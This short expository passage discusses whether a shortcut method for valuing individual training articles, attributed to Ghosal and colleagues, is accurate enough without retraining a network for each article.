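The shortcut is accurate when the deployed network matches the retrained one, as it did on average in the experiments for groups of facts and for one set of books. Valuing a single article requires a closer match, because one article usually changes a model very little, and a mismatch too small to see in an average could still be as large as the article's contribution. Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether the method is reliable enough for this. Checking it would require retraining a network for each article in a sample and comparing the two estimates for each one.
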